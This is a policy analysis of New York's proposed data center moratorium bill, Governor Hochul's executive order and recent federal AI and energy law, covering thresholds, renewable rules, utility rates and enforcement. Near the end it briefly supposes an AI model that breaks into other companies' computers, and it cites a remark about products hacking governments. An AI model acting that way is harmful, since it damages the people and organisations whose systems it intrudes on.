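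Most of the projects that have caused local fights are far above both thresholds. The best known is at the Science and Technology Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) in Genesee County, east of Buffalo. The day before Hochul's order, more than 30 state legislators and several community and environmental groups asked DEC to withhold permits for a data center there until it had completed environmental and cultural reviews, WXXI News reported. The queue includes two 300 MW requests for the STAMP site.

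Other entries in the list match disputed projects covered earlier. "Ranalli SuperDC", at 300 MW in Onondaga County, is the same size as the Lysander proposal and in the same county. "Kenwood Tech Center", at 180 MW in Albany, appears to be the plan for the former convent. The largest request is for 1,935 MW in St. Lawrence County, near the Canadian border.

All of these projects are already large enough to fall under the order. It already pauses those whose developers need discretionary DEC permits and had not completed their applications by 14 July. If the bill were signed, the pause on these projects would have a fixed end date of 31 December 2027, and developers could not avoid it by using routine approvals. The bill would exempt any projects already under construction, but the order might still delay them.

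Gonzalez counts 28 large data centers in the queue, totaling 9,682 MW. That is probably more accurate than the figure in Kelles's newsletter, which describes the queue as more than 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW) of data center proposals. Foley & Lardner reports that the order uses similar language. The queue also includes 1,056 MW for two of Micron's planned computer chip factories near Syracuse, which are not data centers.

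Many of these centers may never open. Large electricity users totaling only about 500 MW, most of them cryptocurrency miners, started operating in New York in the past decade, according to the NYISO Market Monitoring Unit's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026). When the queue totaled 6,055 MW in July 2025, NYISO expected roughly 2,500 to 4,000 MW of it to be on the system by 2035. A year's pause would delay some real projects, along with many applications that were unlikely to be built.

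### An executive order against a statute

The order's legal authority is less certain than a statute's would be. A governor can direct state agencies but cannot make law, and the line between the two is not always clear. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down Governor Hugh Carey's order requiring many state employees to disclose their finances, because it went beyond what the legislature had enacted.

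Davis Wright Tremaine raises doubts about Hochul's order. The governor may lack the authority to suspend permit processing. The order may amount to a new regulation, which an agency would normally have to propose and open to public comment. Developers who have already spent heavily may have "vested rights", meaning the state can no longer change the rules on them. The order can also treat two similar projects differently because DEC had finished checking only one of their applications.

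The doubt about Hochul's authority has some merit. State law sets time limits for DEC to decide on complete applications, which may be why the order does not pause those. The same law gives DEC a limited time to tell applicants whether their paperwork is complete, and a developer could argue that no governor may suspend that duty. Hochul's lawyers could reasonably reply that the state's environmental review law already forbids agencies to approve a project before its review is finished, and that the order is a decision to do the general review first. A court might not rule before the pause ended, and a developer that wants permits from the state has reasons not to sue it.

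Signing the bill would largely settle the question of authority, because the legislature can tell DEC to stop issuing permits, but it would leave the dispute over vested rights unresolved and could make it worse. The order exempts developers with complete applications, while the bill would stop them unless they had started to build. Those developers have often spent the most on engineering and studies, so they would have the strongest grievance.

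Another argument for a statute is that a later governor could rescind the order. Blakeman opposed the pause and could have ended it on taking office in January, but Hochul's victory on 3 November removed that risk for now. Her new term runs to the end of 2030, and both pauses should be over long before then. WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026) reports that the New York Public Interest Research Group, which campaigns against data centers, called her win "overwhelming" and credited her stand on the issue.

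The more likely risk is that Hochul herself changes course. She could narrow the order, add exemptions or withdraw it without anyone's approval, and DPS could end the pause early by finishing a thin review. Foley & Lardner reports that lawyers have compared the order to her handling of congestion pricing, the toll on driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. She halted that program in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and revived it with a lower toll after that year's election. Under the bill, she would need the legislature's agreement to end the one-year moratorium early.

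This protection has modest value for a pause of about a year. It matters more for the bill's permanent rules on electricity rates, renewable power, labor and community benefits, which would still be in force when Hochul's successor took office.

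## The bill's lasting rules and their effect in New York City

The moratorium takes up less than one of the bill's eleven pages. Much of the rest sets permanent rules on efficiency, renewable power, labor, utility rates and help for host communities, and several of these would apply to data centers that are already running. The order addresses some of the same issues, but so far it has produced only studies and voluntary guidance. In New York City, where few projects seem large enough to fall under the moratorium, the permanent rules would probably matter more. How much more is uncertain, because the bill sets no penalty for breaking two of them.

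### Three thresholds

The permanent rules start at three sizes in the New York State Senate's printed version of the bill:

| Peak demand | Rule | Does it apply to existing sites? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW or more | Efficiency goals | Yes | Goals due one year after the law takes effect |
| 5 MW or more | A rising share of renewable electricity | Yes | 2030, 2035 and 2040 |
| 5 MW or more | Wage, apprenticeship and US steel rules | Only when they expand | From the day the law takes effect |
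| 20 MW or more | Separate electricity, gas and water rates | Yes | In force by 1 June 2030 |
| 20 MW or more | Programs for the host community | Only if they add 20 MW or more | PSC starts work within 90 days |

The bill's renewable rule starts at 5 MW, the middle threshold and a quarter of the size at which the bill calls a data center large. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, warned facility managers that the bill could affect existing sites, but described the renewable rule as one for "large data centers".

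The bill's few exemptions would also apply to its permanent rules. The law firm DLA Piper's alert *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the bill as exempting education and medical care, but the bill's text has no such exemption. A bank, a private hospital or a city agency with enough servers would therefore have to follow the permanent rules.

### Efficiency goals from 1 MW

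The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA) would have one year to set efficiency goals for data centers, working with the PSC, NYISO and the state's Climate Action Council. The goals would have to match the targets in New York's 2019 climate law and cover the reuse of waste heat. Reuse is more practical in Manhattan than at a rural site upstate because data centers in Manhattan are close to buildings that need heat.

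Existing operators would get two years to comply, but the bill does not specify when the two years begin. If Hochul signed it on 31 December 2026 and NYSERDA took the full year it is allowed, it would publish the goals at the end of 2027. Existing operators would have until the end of either 2028 or 2029. A center that opened during 2027 would get only one year, and on the stricter reading that year could end on the day NYSERDA published the goals. The bill sets no penalty for missing the goals.

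### Renewable power from 5 MW

Each data center of 5 MW or more would have to prove every year that part of its electricity came from renewable sources. The required share would be one third from 2030 through 2034, two thirds from 2035 through 2039, and 90 percent from 2040. An independent reviewer acceptable to the PSC would have to verify the figures.

For example, an existing Manhattan site with a peak load of 8 MW that runs at 80 percent of its peak on average would use 8 × 0.8 × 8,760 = 56,064 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 8,200 New York households. If its use stayed the same, it would need the amounts below. The last column gives the cost of covering them with renewable energy certificates at New York's 2024 prices.

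| From | Share | Renewable electricity a year | Cost of New York certificates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | One third | 18,688 MWh | $0.6 million to $0.8 million |
| 2035 | Two thirds | 37,376 MWh | $1.2 million to $1.7 million |
| 2040 | 90 percent | 50,458 MWh | $1.6 million to $2.3 million |

Solar panels on the site could supply far less than the required share. One megawatt of panels in New York produces very roughly 1,200 megawatt-hours a year, so the 2030 share alone would take about 16 MW of panels, covering more than 15 acres, or about three Manhattan blocks. A separate rule in the bill requires centers of this size to generate as much renewable energy on site as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible", which might be almost none for a center on a few floors of a Manhattan tower.

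The operator would have to buy the rest. It could sign a long-term contract with a wind, solar or hydroelectric plant. If the PSC allowed it, the operator could also keep its present electricity supply and buy renewable energy certificates. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation and can be sold separately from the power. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, analyzed an earlier New York bill with similar targets and found that New York certificates cost $31 to $45 each in 2024, while Texas certificates cost $1 to $3.

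The bill does not settle whether Texas certificates would count. If they did, the Manhattan site could meet its 2030 target for between $19,000 and $56,000 a year, and the rule would have very little effect. Meeting the target with New York certificates would add about 1 to 1.5 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour the site used. Certificate prices could be quite different by 2030, especially if many data centers were buying at once.

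The PSC would also have to decide whether an operator could count the hydroelectric power already in its ordinary grid supply, and whether the renewable plant would have to be able to deliver electricity to New York. Nuclear power would probably not count, because the bill uses the definition of renewable energy in the 2019 climate law, which leaves nuclear out.

A requirement to deliver the power into the city itself would be much harder to meet. The New York City Comptroller's *Meeting New York City's Energy Demand Challenge* calls two projects foundational to the state's energy transition: the Champlain Hudson Power Express, a transmission line that carries Canadian hydropower to Queens, and the Empire Wind offshore wind farm. When the comptroller published the report, the line was out of service and the wind farm was unfinished. Local Law 97 also limits emissions from large buildings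 in the city, and owners can meet part of their obligation with certificates for renewable power delivered to the city. The bill does not address whether an operator could count the same certificate under both laws.

The larger gap is enforcement. The PSC could reject a poor verification report, but the renewable rules include no fine and don't let the state close a site that misses its target. The state might ask a court to order compliance, but an operator that expected no fine would still have less reason to sign an expensive contract in 2029.

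### Wages, apprentices and steel

The labor rules also start at 5 MW, but they cover new construction and expansions, so an existing site that never expanded would not have to meet the construction terms. A 4 MW center that added 1 MW, for example, would have to meet them.

Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, the hourly pay and benefits that New York sets for each trade on public works. The bill exempts projects built under a union agreement signed before hiring, since such agreements normally set pay. Owners would also have to use apprenticeship programs, or other training in industries without them. They would have to use iron and steel made wholly or substantially in the United States. Cleaners, guards and other building service workers on a covered project would also be entitled to prevailing wages.

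The labor commissioner would enforce these rules in most of the state. For projects with a permit from a city of more than one million people, the city's comptroller would enforce them, and New York City is the only one that large. The comptroller already enforces prevailing wages on the city's public works and could issue rules and orders for data centers in the same way. Voters elect the comptroller separately from the mayor, so Mamdani would not control this part of the law.

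### Separate rates and community programs from 20 MW

The bill would require electric, gas and water utilities to put large data centers in their own rate class, a group of customers with its own schedule of prices. Customers in that class would have to pay the full cost of their service, including new equipment, running costs and the utility's return on its investment. The PSC would also adjust the prices each year so that large data centers paid for any increase they had caused in the price of electricity, gas or water.

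If a utility spent $60 million on a substation for one large data center, the bill would make the center's rate class pay the whole sum plus the utility's return, and households would pay none of it. But if the center was the only customer in its class and closed after three years, nobody would be left to pay. The bill lets state regulators require a bond, insurance or another guarantee against this, but does not make them do so. This example does not show whether data centers are raising other customers' bills.

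The PSC could not approve a utility's request to change its rates unless the request included the new class. Read literally, this covers even utilities with no large data centers. Before it could raise its rates, a small water company would have to set prices for customers it may never have. The bill also requires municipal water systems to file the new class with the PSC. That appears to include New York City's system, even though the city's Water Board sets its rates.

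Under a separate program, new large data centers would pay for improvements in the city, town or village around them. The same would apply to existing ones that added 20 MW or more. The money would go toward:

- heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents' homes, with priority for low- and moderate-income households and disadvantaged communities;
- local infrastructure such as broadband, drinking water systems and noise barriers;
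- measures to prevent water shortages, pollution and strain on sewers.

The PSC would set the amounts for the first two, based on the center's demand, the number of utility customers nearby and what residents asked for. For water, the data center would have to pay for whatever was needed to "fully prevent" the harm, which could be expensive in a town with a small well field. If Hochul signed the bill on 31 December, the PSC would have to begin work on the program by 31 March 2027. The Long Island Power Authority would run an equivalent program in its own territory.

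### What the order has delivered

The order gave state agencies assignments on several of the same subjects. They had completed one of the four below by early December.

| Subject | The bill | The order | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host communities | Compulsory programs; PSC decides the amount | Voluntary Community Investment Framework | Published 15 September |
| Grid costs | Separate rate class that pays all its own costs | DPS to "consider" a Grid Acceleration Fund | No decision; staff paper due 12 February 2027 |
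| Connections to the grid | No direct equivalent | Working group within 60 days and a report within 90 | No clear public sign of either |
| Water | Separate rates and measures to prevent local harm | DEC to review its rules on water withdrawals | Report due July 2027 |

The Community Investment Framework is a guide for local governments that negotiate with developers. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had 60 days to write it and finished three days late. The framework recommends that developers invest at least $1 million in the community for each megawatt of demand, or $50 million for a 50 MW center, according to Infobae's *Nueva York fija en USD 1 millón por megavatio la inversión comunitaria* (2026). The money could pay for roads, housing, childcare, schools or job training. The framework also recommends annual public reports on energy and water use, as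 well as limits on the confidentiality agreements that developers ask local governments to sign.

Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) found the sum well above what developers typically pay in agreements with host communities, and questioned whether the state would ever make it binding. Morales (2026), in *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*, reported that the proposal could bring New York towns more than $9 billion. That is about what the 9,682 MW of large data centers in Gonzalez's count would pay if developers built every one and every town got the full amount, neither of which is likely.

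Hope Knight, who runs Empire State Development, justified the request by pointing out that data centers "are not major local job generators", according to CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. A town that cannot expect many permanent jobs has a good reason to ask for money instead, but it may have little power to insist when the developer can take the project to the next town. The bill would largely remove that problem within New York, because a developer would have to fund a program wherever it built. However, the framework gives towns a figure they can quote now, while the PSC could set a lower one.

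The bill and the framework also differ on what the money is for. The bill names heat pumps and other home energy equipment as one of the program's main purposes. In August, the Building Decarbonization Coalition and 46 other organizations asked the state in a letter, *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), to make the same equipment explicitly eligible under the framework. Infobae's account of the published version does not list that equipment.

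The Grid Acceleration Fund is still only an idea. Data centers would pay into it for grid improvements and clean energy, and it could include an insurance pool for equipment left without a user, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). An insurance pool would deal with the abandoned substation better than the bill's optional guarantees. DPS may also look at making data centers pay for new clean power plants or batteries of their own, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports. If DPS adopted both ideas, the order could give stronger protection than the bill on this point, but the order only requires DPS to consider them.

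The working group should have existed by 12 September, and the 90-day deadline for a report passed on 12 October. Law firms disagree about who owed the report. Davis Polk describes it as the group's own report on connecting data centers and dividing the costs. Phillips Lytle (2026) describes a report by transmission line owners on how they study a data center's effects on the grid. The firms may be describing two different documents. The agencies may have done the work without announcing it, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that they missed the deadline.

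The water review is narrower than the bill's water rules. DEC must report on whether its regulations on taking water from rivers, lakes and wells need to change for data centers. A data center that buys its water from a town would mostly fall outside those regulations but could still be subject to the bill's separate rates.

### Hochul's two September announcements

On 15 September, Hochul announced the Community Investment Framework, which was about data centers. A separate announcement on 21 September was about companies that develop AI models.

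Hallum's *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (2026) presented the second announcement as new reporting rules for data center developers and operators. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) contradicts this, attributing the rules to the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, which requires AI developers to register with the state. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) covered the same event, where Hochul also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

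A company that both develops AI models and owns data centers may have to follow both sets of rules. But the 21 September announcement did not put any of the data center bill's provisions into effect.

### Data centers in the city

No official list of New York City's data centers and their sizes appears to exist. The bill would require DEC to produce one for the whole state. The best available figures are the estimate of 120 to 140 data centers statewide and the count that puts most of them in Manhattan and Buffalo. Together they suggest that the city has several dozen.

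Most data centers in the city are probably small. If 50 centers in the city accounted for all 657 MW in the New York–New Jersey market, they would average 13 MW each. The real average must be lower because New Jersey has many data centers. However, market figures like these can leave out server rooms that companies run for themselves.

Manhattan's data centers also serve a different purpose from the giant ones proposed upstate. Some of the best known are in old communications buildings such as 60 Hudson Street, once the headquarters of Western Union. Network companies rent space there because so many cables meet there, and financial firms want short connections to their trading partners. Companies training AI models have less need to be in Manhattan.

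None of the projects at the center of the fight over the bill is in New York City, but a developer there could still be planning one of 20 MW or more. NYISO's public queue can leave out projects of that size, so Con Edison, the city's main electric utility, could be handling a 30 MW request that outsiders cannot see.

Even a large project in the city might avoid the pause, because converting an existing building that uses city water may require few DEC approvals. The permanent rules do not depend on DEC permits, and the ones on efficiency and renewable power would apply even to sites that opened decades ago.

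The rules' reach would depend on how the state applied the bill's test of common ownership or control to shared buildings. The bill defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. A landlord does not normally have that power over a tenant, so regulators would probably count each tenant's data center separately. If two unrelated companies with 4 MW each shared the 8 MW site in the example, neither would have to buy renewable power.

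On balance, the permanent rules would matter more in the city than the pause, partly because the pause would do little there. The efficiency goals would apply to the most sites and the renewable rule could cost the most, but neither has a stated penalty. The labor rules have the clearest enforcement, though they would apply only when someone builds or expands a data center. The separate rates and community programs would matter only if the city had data centers of 20 MW or more.

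Mamdani would also see little of the effect in his current term, which ends in December 2029. The renewable targets start in January 2030, and utilities have until June 2030 to introduce the new rates.

### The missing energy data

The bill would supply some of the information that Mamdani told WIRED was missing. DEC would have to report total electricity and water use, where the electricity comes from, and how much greenhouse gas each existing center emits. That would be far more than the public has now. But the bill requires only one report, due in mid-2028 if Hochul signed at the end of December, and does not expressly require data center companies to give DEC their figures. DEC could get electricity totals from the utilities, which meter them, but might have to estimate the rest.

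The renewable rule would produce figures every year. To show that the Manhattan site had met its one-third target, a reviewer would need to know that it used 56,064 megawatt-hours. But the bill does not require anyone to publish that number, and sites under 5 MW would not have to report their electricity use.

None of this would let Mamdani calculate the cost of a single query, because the bill does not require AI companies to report how many queries they handle.

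The city could improve the building-level data without waiting for the state. Its benchmarking law already requires owners of most large buildings to report their energy and water use each year, and the city publishes the results. Those figures usually cover a whole building, so they don't show how much a data center on a few floors uses. Mamdani could ask the City Council to require separate figures for data centers above a certain size.

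## Whether federal law on AI has been abandoned

Mamdani's phrase "complete abdication of federal law" could mean that no federal statute governs AI models, that federal agencies don't enforce existing law against AI companies, or that no federal rule covers the costs and impacts of data centers. When he spoke on 19 October, the claim about models was close to true and the claim about enforcement was exaggerated. The claim about data centers, which has the most bearing on the New York bill, was partly true, but a law President Trump signed on 3 December has since made that claim much weaker on costs.

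### Federal law on AI models

Congress had passed no general law on how companies build, test or release AI models by 19 October, and it still had not done so by early December. It had passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But a company does not need a federal license to train or release a powerful model.

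Mamdani's other remarks that evening suggest that this was mainly what he meant. According to TechRadar, he complained that people discuss AI as though only its current developers could regulate it. He thought the companies wanted to escape accountability without hurting their value when they went public.

The Trump administration has been active on AI law, mostly working to reduce it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban.

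Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome, and put at risk some federal broadband money for states with such laws. The AI Now Institute, which co-hosted the Webster Hall event, sees a federal drive to preempt, or override, state and local authority to benefit AI data centers.

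A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. But the order said the bill should not preempt state laws on child safety or on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A pause like New York's was therefore largely outside the preemption Trump sought.

In October 2026, the federal government also announced a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A task force can lead to rules, but companies face no new requirements until Congress or an agency adopts them.

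### Enforcement of existing law

At Webster Hall, Mamdani also said that current laws could hold AI companies accountable. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden and is Mamdani's choice to lead the city's Economic Development Board, made a similar argument. The AI industry had called for exemptions from antitrust law so that companies could agree to slow development and make their models safer. Khan said companies needed no exemption "to make sure your products are not hacking other governments", Yildirim reported.

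Laws against fraud, computer intrusion and deceptive marketing apply whether or not a company uses AI, so it is hard to say that federal law is missing. But Mamdani and Khan could say, without contradicting themselves, that federal officials have abandoned their duty to enforce it.

The enforcement record is mixed. In September 2024 the FTC under Khan announced five cases over deceptive claims about AI or harmful uses of it. A year later, under Trump, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. In December 2025 it cancelled a Khan-era settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited Trump's AI policy as a reason. The FTC appears to have retreated from Khan's approach, but it has not completely abandoned its role, because it is still investigating the largest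 companies.

Mamdani's examples only weakly support his claim about current laws, because neither holds AI developers responsible for what their models do. The ban on generative AI for younger students is the city's decision about its own schools, and the measure on property listings applies to real estate agents.

### Data centers before the December law

Some federal law already covered the impacts of data centers in October. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, the energy equipment for these projects may need approval under laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. State agencies often issue those approvals under authority the federal government delegates to them, so DEC may be applying federal law when it reviews an air permit for a data center's power plant. Federal law does much less to address noise, farmland or whether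 a town wants the building.

The federal government had mostly produced promises and proposals on costs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March, according to a Senate resolution from Senator Rick Scott's office. They agreed to pay for the new power generation and grid upgrades their data centers needed. They also accepted special electricity rates with minimum payments, owed even if they used less power than planned. In addition, they promised to invest in local communities and help grid operators in emergencies.

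The White House's data center ratepayer pledge has no penalties and nobody can sue to enforce it, as Mondaq's *The New Political Economy Of Data Center Power* explains. It may still help consumer advocates, who can cite it in state rate cases as a standard the industry has accepted. In July the White House added 187 utilities, cooperatives and data center developers to the pledge, along with 23 governors, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*.

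The House passed a bill on the same subject in September, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3 (CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*). The bill was weaker than its name suggests, because state regulators would have had to consider charging users of 100 MW or more the full cost of upgrades but could have rejected the idea. It got 57 votes in the Senate, where Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026).

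The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, had gone further. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that in June it told regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centers, though it did less than the Trump administration wanted. The instruction went to all six operators that FERC fully regulates, including NYISO.

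Senate negotiators had also published the bill that Trump would later sign. They unveiled it on 30 September, according to Akin's *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), nearly three weeks before Mamdani spoke. He could fairly have said on 19 October that no binding federal rule specifically made data centers pay their own way, but "complete abdication" was a poor description of what Congress and FERC were doing about it.

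### The federal act of 3 December

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) is mainly a law to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December. House Democrats opposed it 165 to 46, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). Of New York's two Democratic leaders in Congress, Senator Chuck Schumer supported it, while Representative Hakeem Jeffries raised concerns about environmental law and tribal sovereignty, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

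Section 2107, "Ratepayer Protection", matters most here. It treats transmission and retail charges separately because FERC regulates interstate transmission rates, while state regulators set retail rates.

On transmission, FERC has 90 days, until 3 March 2027, to revise its 1994 pricing policy and propose a rule. It must issue the final rule within a year of the proposal (Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*), so the final rule should arrive by about March 2028. The September draft would have allowed about two and a half years for the whole process, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), so Congress roughly halved the time.

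Under the new policy, a data center's transmission charges must reflect both the cost of the existing grid and a reasonable share of the extra cost of serving that data center. Utilities must also credit the extra payments against what they collect from everyone else. For example, if a utility needed $500 million a year to run its transmission system and data centers paid $20 million of that for their own new equipment, it could collect only $480 million through its ordinary charges. Data centers that agree to be cut off at busy times will get a lower rate, but the act does not specify how much lower.

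The retail part bars utilities from charging other customers for the added cost of serving a data center, including the cost of new power plants, storage, transmission and local lines. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays* (2026) describes the added cost as what the utility would have avoided spending if it had never agreed to serve the site.

If a utility must replace a worn-out transformer for $4 million and instead buys a larger one for $10 million because a data center is coming, the added cost is $6 million, and households may still have to pay the other $4 million. The utility and the developer could easily disagree about whether the old transformer needed replacing. State regulators will have to settle many such disputes before anyone knows how much protection the rule gives.

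Reports differ on the minimum size of data center that the act covers. Coin Insider found no minimum, while TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* gives 20 MW. Both may be right, because in the September draft the transmission rules had no minimum and the retail rules started at 20 MW. The draft also limited most of the retail rules to data centers that connected after the law took effect, which probably explains why some accounts of the act refer to existing data centers and others only to new ones.

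The act appears to be less strict than some officials have said. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that under the law a developer has "got to develop power to supply it", according to WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*. But Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), a law firm's guide to the version the Senate passed, describes this as something states may require. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that a developer can plan to pay for the added demand instead of building a power source.

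The projected savings vary too. Trump predicted that the law would save a typical household at least $400 a year, while the research firm Rhodium Group estimated $50 to $78 a year by 2040. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, expected data centers to pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy. Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) took the Rhodium and Grid Strategies estimates from a statement by Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the act and had an obvious interest in showing that it would work. Even so, the household savings he cited are far below Trump's figure.

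The act strengthens federal rules on data centers' costs but weakens federal review of their environmental impacts. Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that transmission and data center costs made up about a quarter of the bill and that the rest rewrote long-standing environmental laws (KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026)). Federal agencies will have one or two years to finish environmental reviews and will consider fewer alternatives. Fewer opponents will be able to sue, they will have less time to do so, and courts will have less power to stop construction.

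These changes may matter less in New York than on federal land. A conservation group told Utah Public Radio that the administration would have two years to push through data center permits there. The main federal review law applies when a federal agency approves or pays for a project. Many New York data centers would depend mainly on state and local approvals, and New York has its own environmental review law.

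The ratepayer section may change again. Senators proposed tightening an exemption from it but left the change out of the version they passed in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). On the day Trump signed the act, the Senate passed an amendment with clarifying and technical edits, which may include the tighter exemption.

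### What the act would leave for New York's bill to do

The federal act does not appear to preempt the New York bill's rules on electricity rates. The September draft kept retail rates under state control and set only a minimum that data centers must pay. Reports on the later text agree that states can go further. *Would federal BAAJA permitting reforms require data center developers to pay* (Pearce, 2026) found that states could charge data centers more than they cost to serve and use the surplus to lower other customers' bills.

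The two laws would overlap a good deal. The table compares them, using the September draft for details of the federal retail rules.

| | Federal act | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Electricity | Electricity, gas and water |
| Size for retail rules | 20 MW, counting several sites under one owner | 20 MW at one site |
| Existing data centers | Mostly exempt from the retail rules; FERC's transmission pricing can cover them | Covered |
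| What they pay | At least the added cost of serving them | The full cost of service, plus any price increase they cause |
| If a data center closes early | Owner still owes the unpaid cost, and the utility must get security before it builds | Regulators may require security |
| Timing | FERC proposal due by 3 March 2027 | Separate rates due by 1 June 2030 |

The bill's electricity rules would now add fairly little to federal law for a new 50 MW data center. The bill mainly adds rules for existing data centers and for gas and water, and a yearly adjustment for price increases.

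The federal act is stronger on abandoned equipment because it requires financial security, while the bill leaves that decision to regulators. The act could also cover some smaller sites. If the final text kept the draft's definition, a company that opened 12 MW centers in Manhattan and Buffalo would reach the 20 MW threshold, while the bill would count the two separately.

The act also supports Hochul's demand that data centers bring their own power or pay a premium, since it recognizes that states may require new generation as a condition of service. The September draft also let states give data centers worse rates and lower connection priority than factories. New York could use that authority to prioritize Micron's planned chip plants over data centers for electricity.

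Under Hochul's order, DPS staff must publish their proposal on connections and costs by 12 February 2027, 19 days before FERC's deadline. They may have to revise it once they see the federal rule.

A different proposal in Congress is a more serious threat to the bill's rate rules. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced the No Harm Data Centers Act in March 2026. It would give FERC "sole authority" over retail electricity rates for data centers above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress passed it, New York could lose the power to set rates for most of the large projects in the NYISO queue. Democrats will control both houses from January, but state utility regulators want to keep that power, and the December act supports their position.

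### From federal inaction to a wider state pause

A supporter of the bill could use Mamdani's remark to argue that New York should go beyond the governor's order, because Washington has not acted on AI and states and cities can. Mamdani did not make this argument himself.

The first step is mostly true of AI models but, since December, mostly false of data centers' electricity costs. The second step is true. State regulators set retail rates and decide where power lines go (Glosser 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*), and states and towns control land use and many environmental permits. By March, the Smart Electric Power Alliance, a research group, had counted 77 special rate plans for large electricity users, pending or in force, across 36 states.

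The conclusion is the weak part of the argument, because the bill's pause would stop DEC from approving certain buildings but would not make a company test its models, report dangerous behavior or protect children who use its chatbots. A model that breaks into other companies' computers would be just as dangerous if its developer trained it in Virginia, and a New Yorker could still use it. Anyone worried about the lack of federal law on AI models has a better reason to support the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, than a pause on permits.

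A pause could affect AI development indirectly by making computing power scarce or expensive, but only if companies couldn't build elsewhere. New York has such a small share of the country's data centers that a one-year delay there would probably move some projects to other states without slowing AI much. The effect could be larger if many states adopted pauses. POWER reported in July that 14 states were considering moratoriums or bans.

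The argument is stronger when it is about the data centers themselves. Federal law leaves most decisions about local water supplies, noise and land use to states and towns, and the December act gives communities fewer ways to challenge the federal approvals that some projects need. New York therefore has good reason to examine those impacts itself. But this supports state regulation in general, and Hochul's order already provides a pause and a study. Supporters of the wider pause also have to explain why data centers of 20 to 50 MW need to wait, or why the order's exemptions are too generous.

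Some opponents of data centers want the federal government to stay out of these decisions. In *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, the AI Now Institute, one of the event's hosts, asks Congress to keep data center permits "firmly under state and local control". The institute would therefore regard federal inaction on permits as a success, provided that Washington also let the states act.

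### The China argument and Trump's response to New York

The Trump administration answers the charge of abdication by saying it has chosen restraint to keep the United States ahead of China. According to Yildirim, Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and claimed that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centers. In November he told senators that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want" (The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*).

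There is a serious argument behind this. Training and running the most capable models take a lot of electricity and computing power. If American companies cannot build enough data centers, Chinese companies could catch up, or American companies could move some of their work abroad. New safety rules could also take up engineers' time or delay releases.

Mamdani replied at Webster Hall that national discussion of AI is too often "framed in this language of an arms race with China" and that human concerns get pushed aside. He said people should look to what comes after the Trump administration and called for a different way of thinking about accountability. He objected to putting competition above everything else, but did not dispute that the competition exists or say how much of the American lead he would risk.

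Neither side's argument settles much about the New York bill. A project that leaves New York because of a one-year pause is much more likely to go to Ohio or Virginia than to China, so the threat to the American lead looks small. That threat would be much harder to dismiss under a national moratorium. The China argument is also weaker against charging data centers for their electricity, which Trump himself supports, than against limiting their construction.

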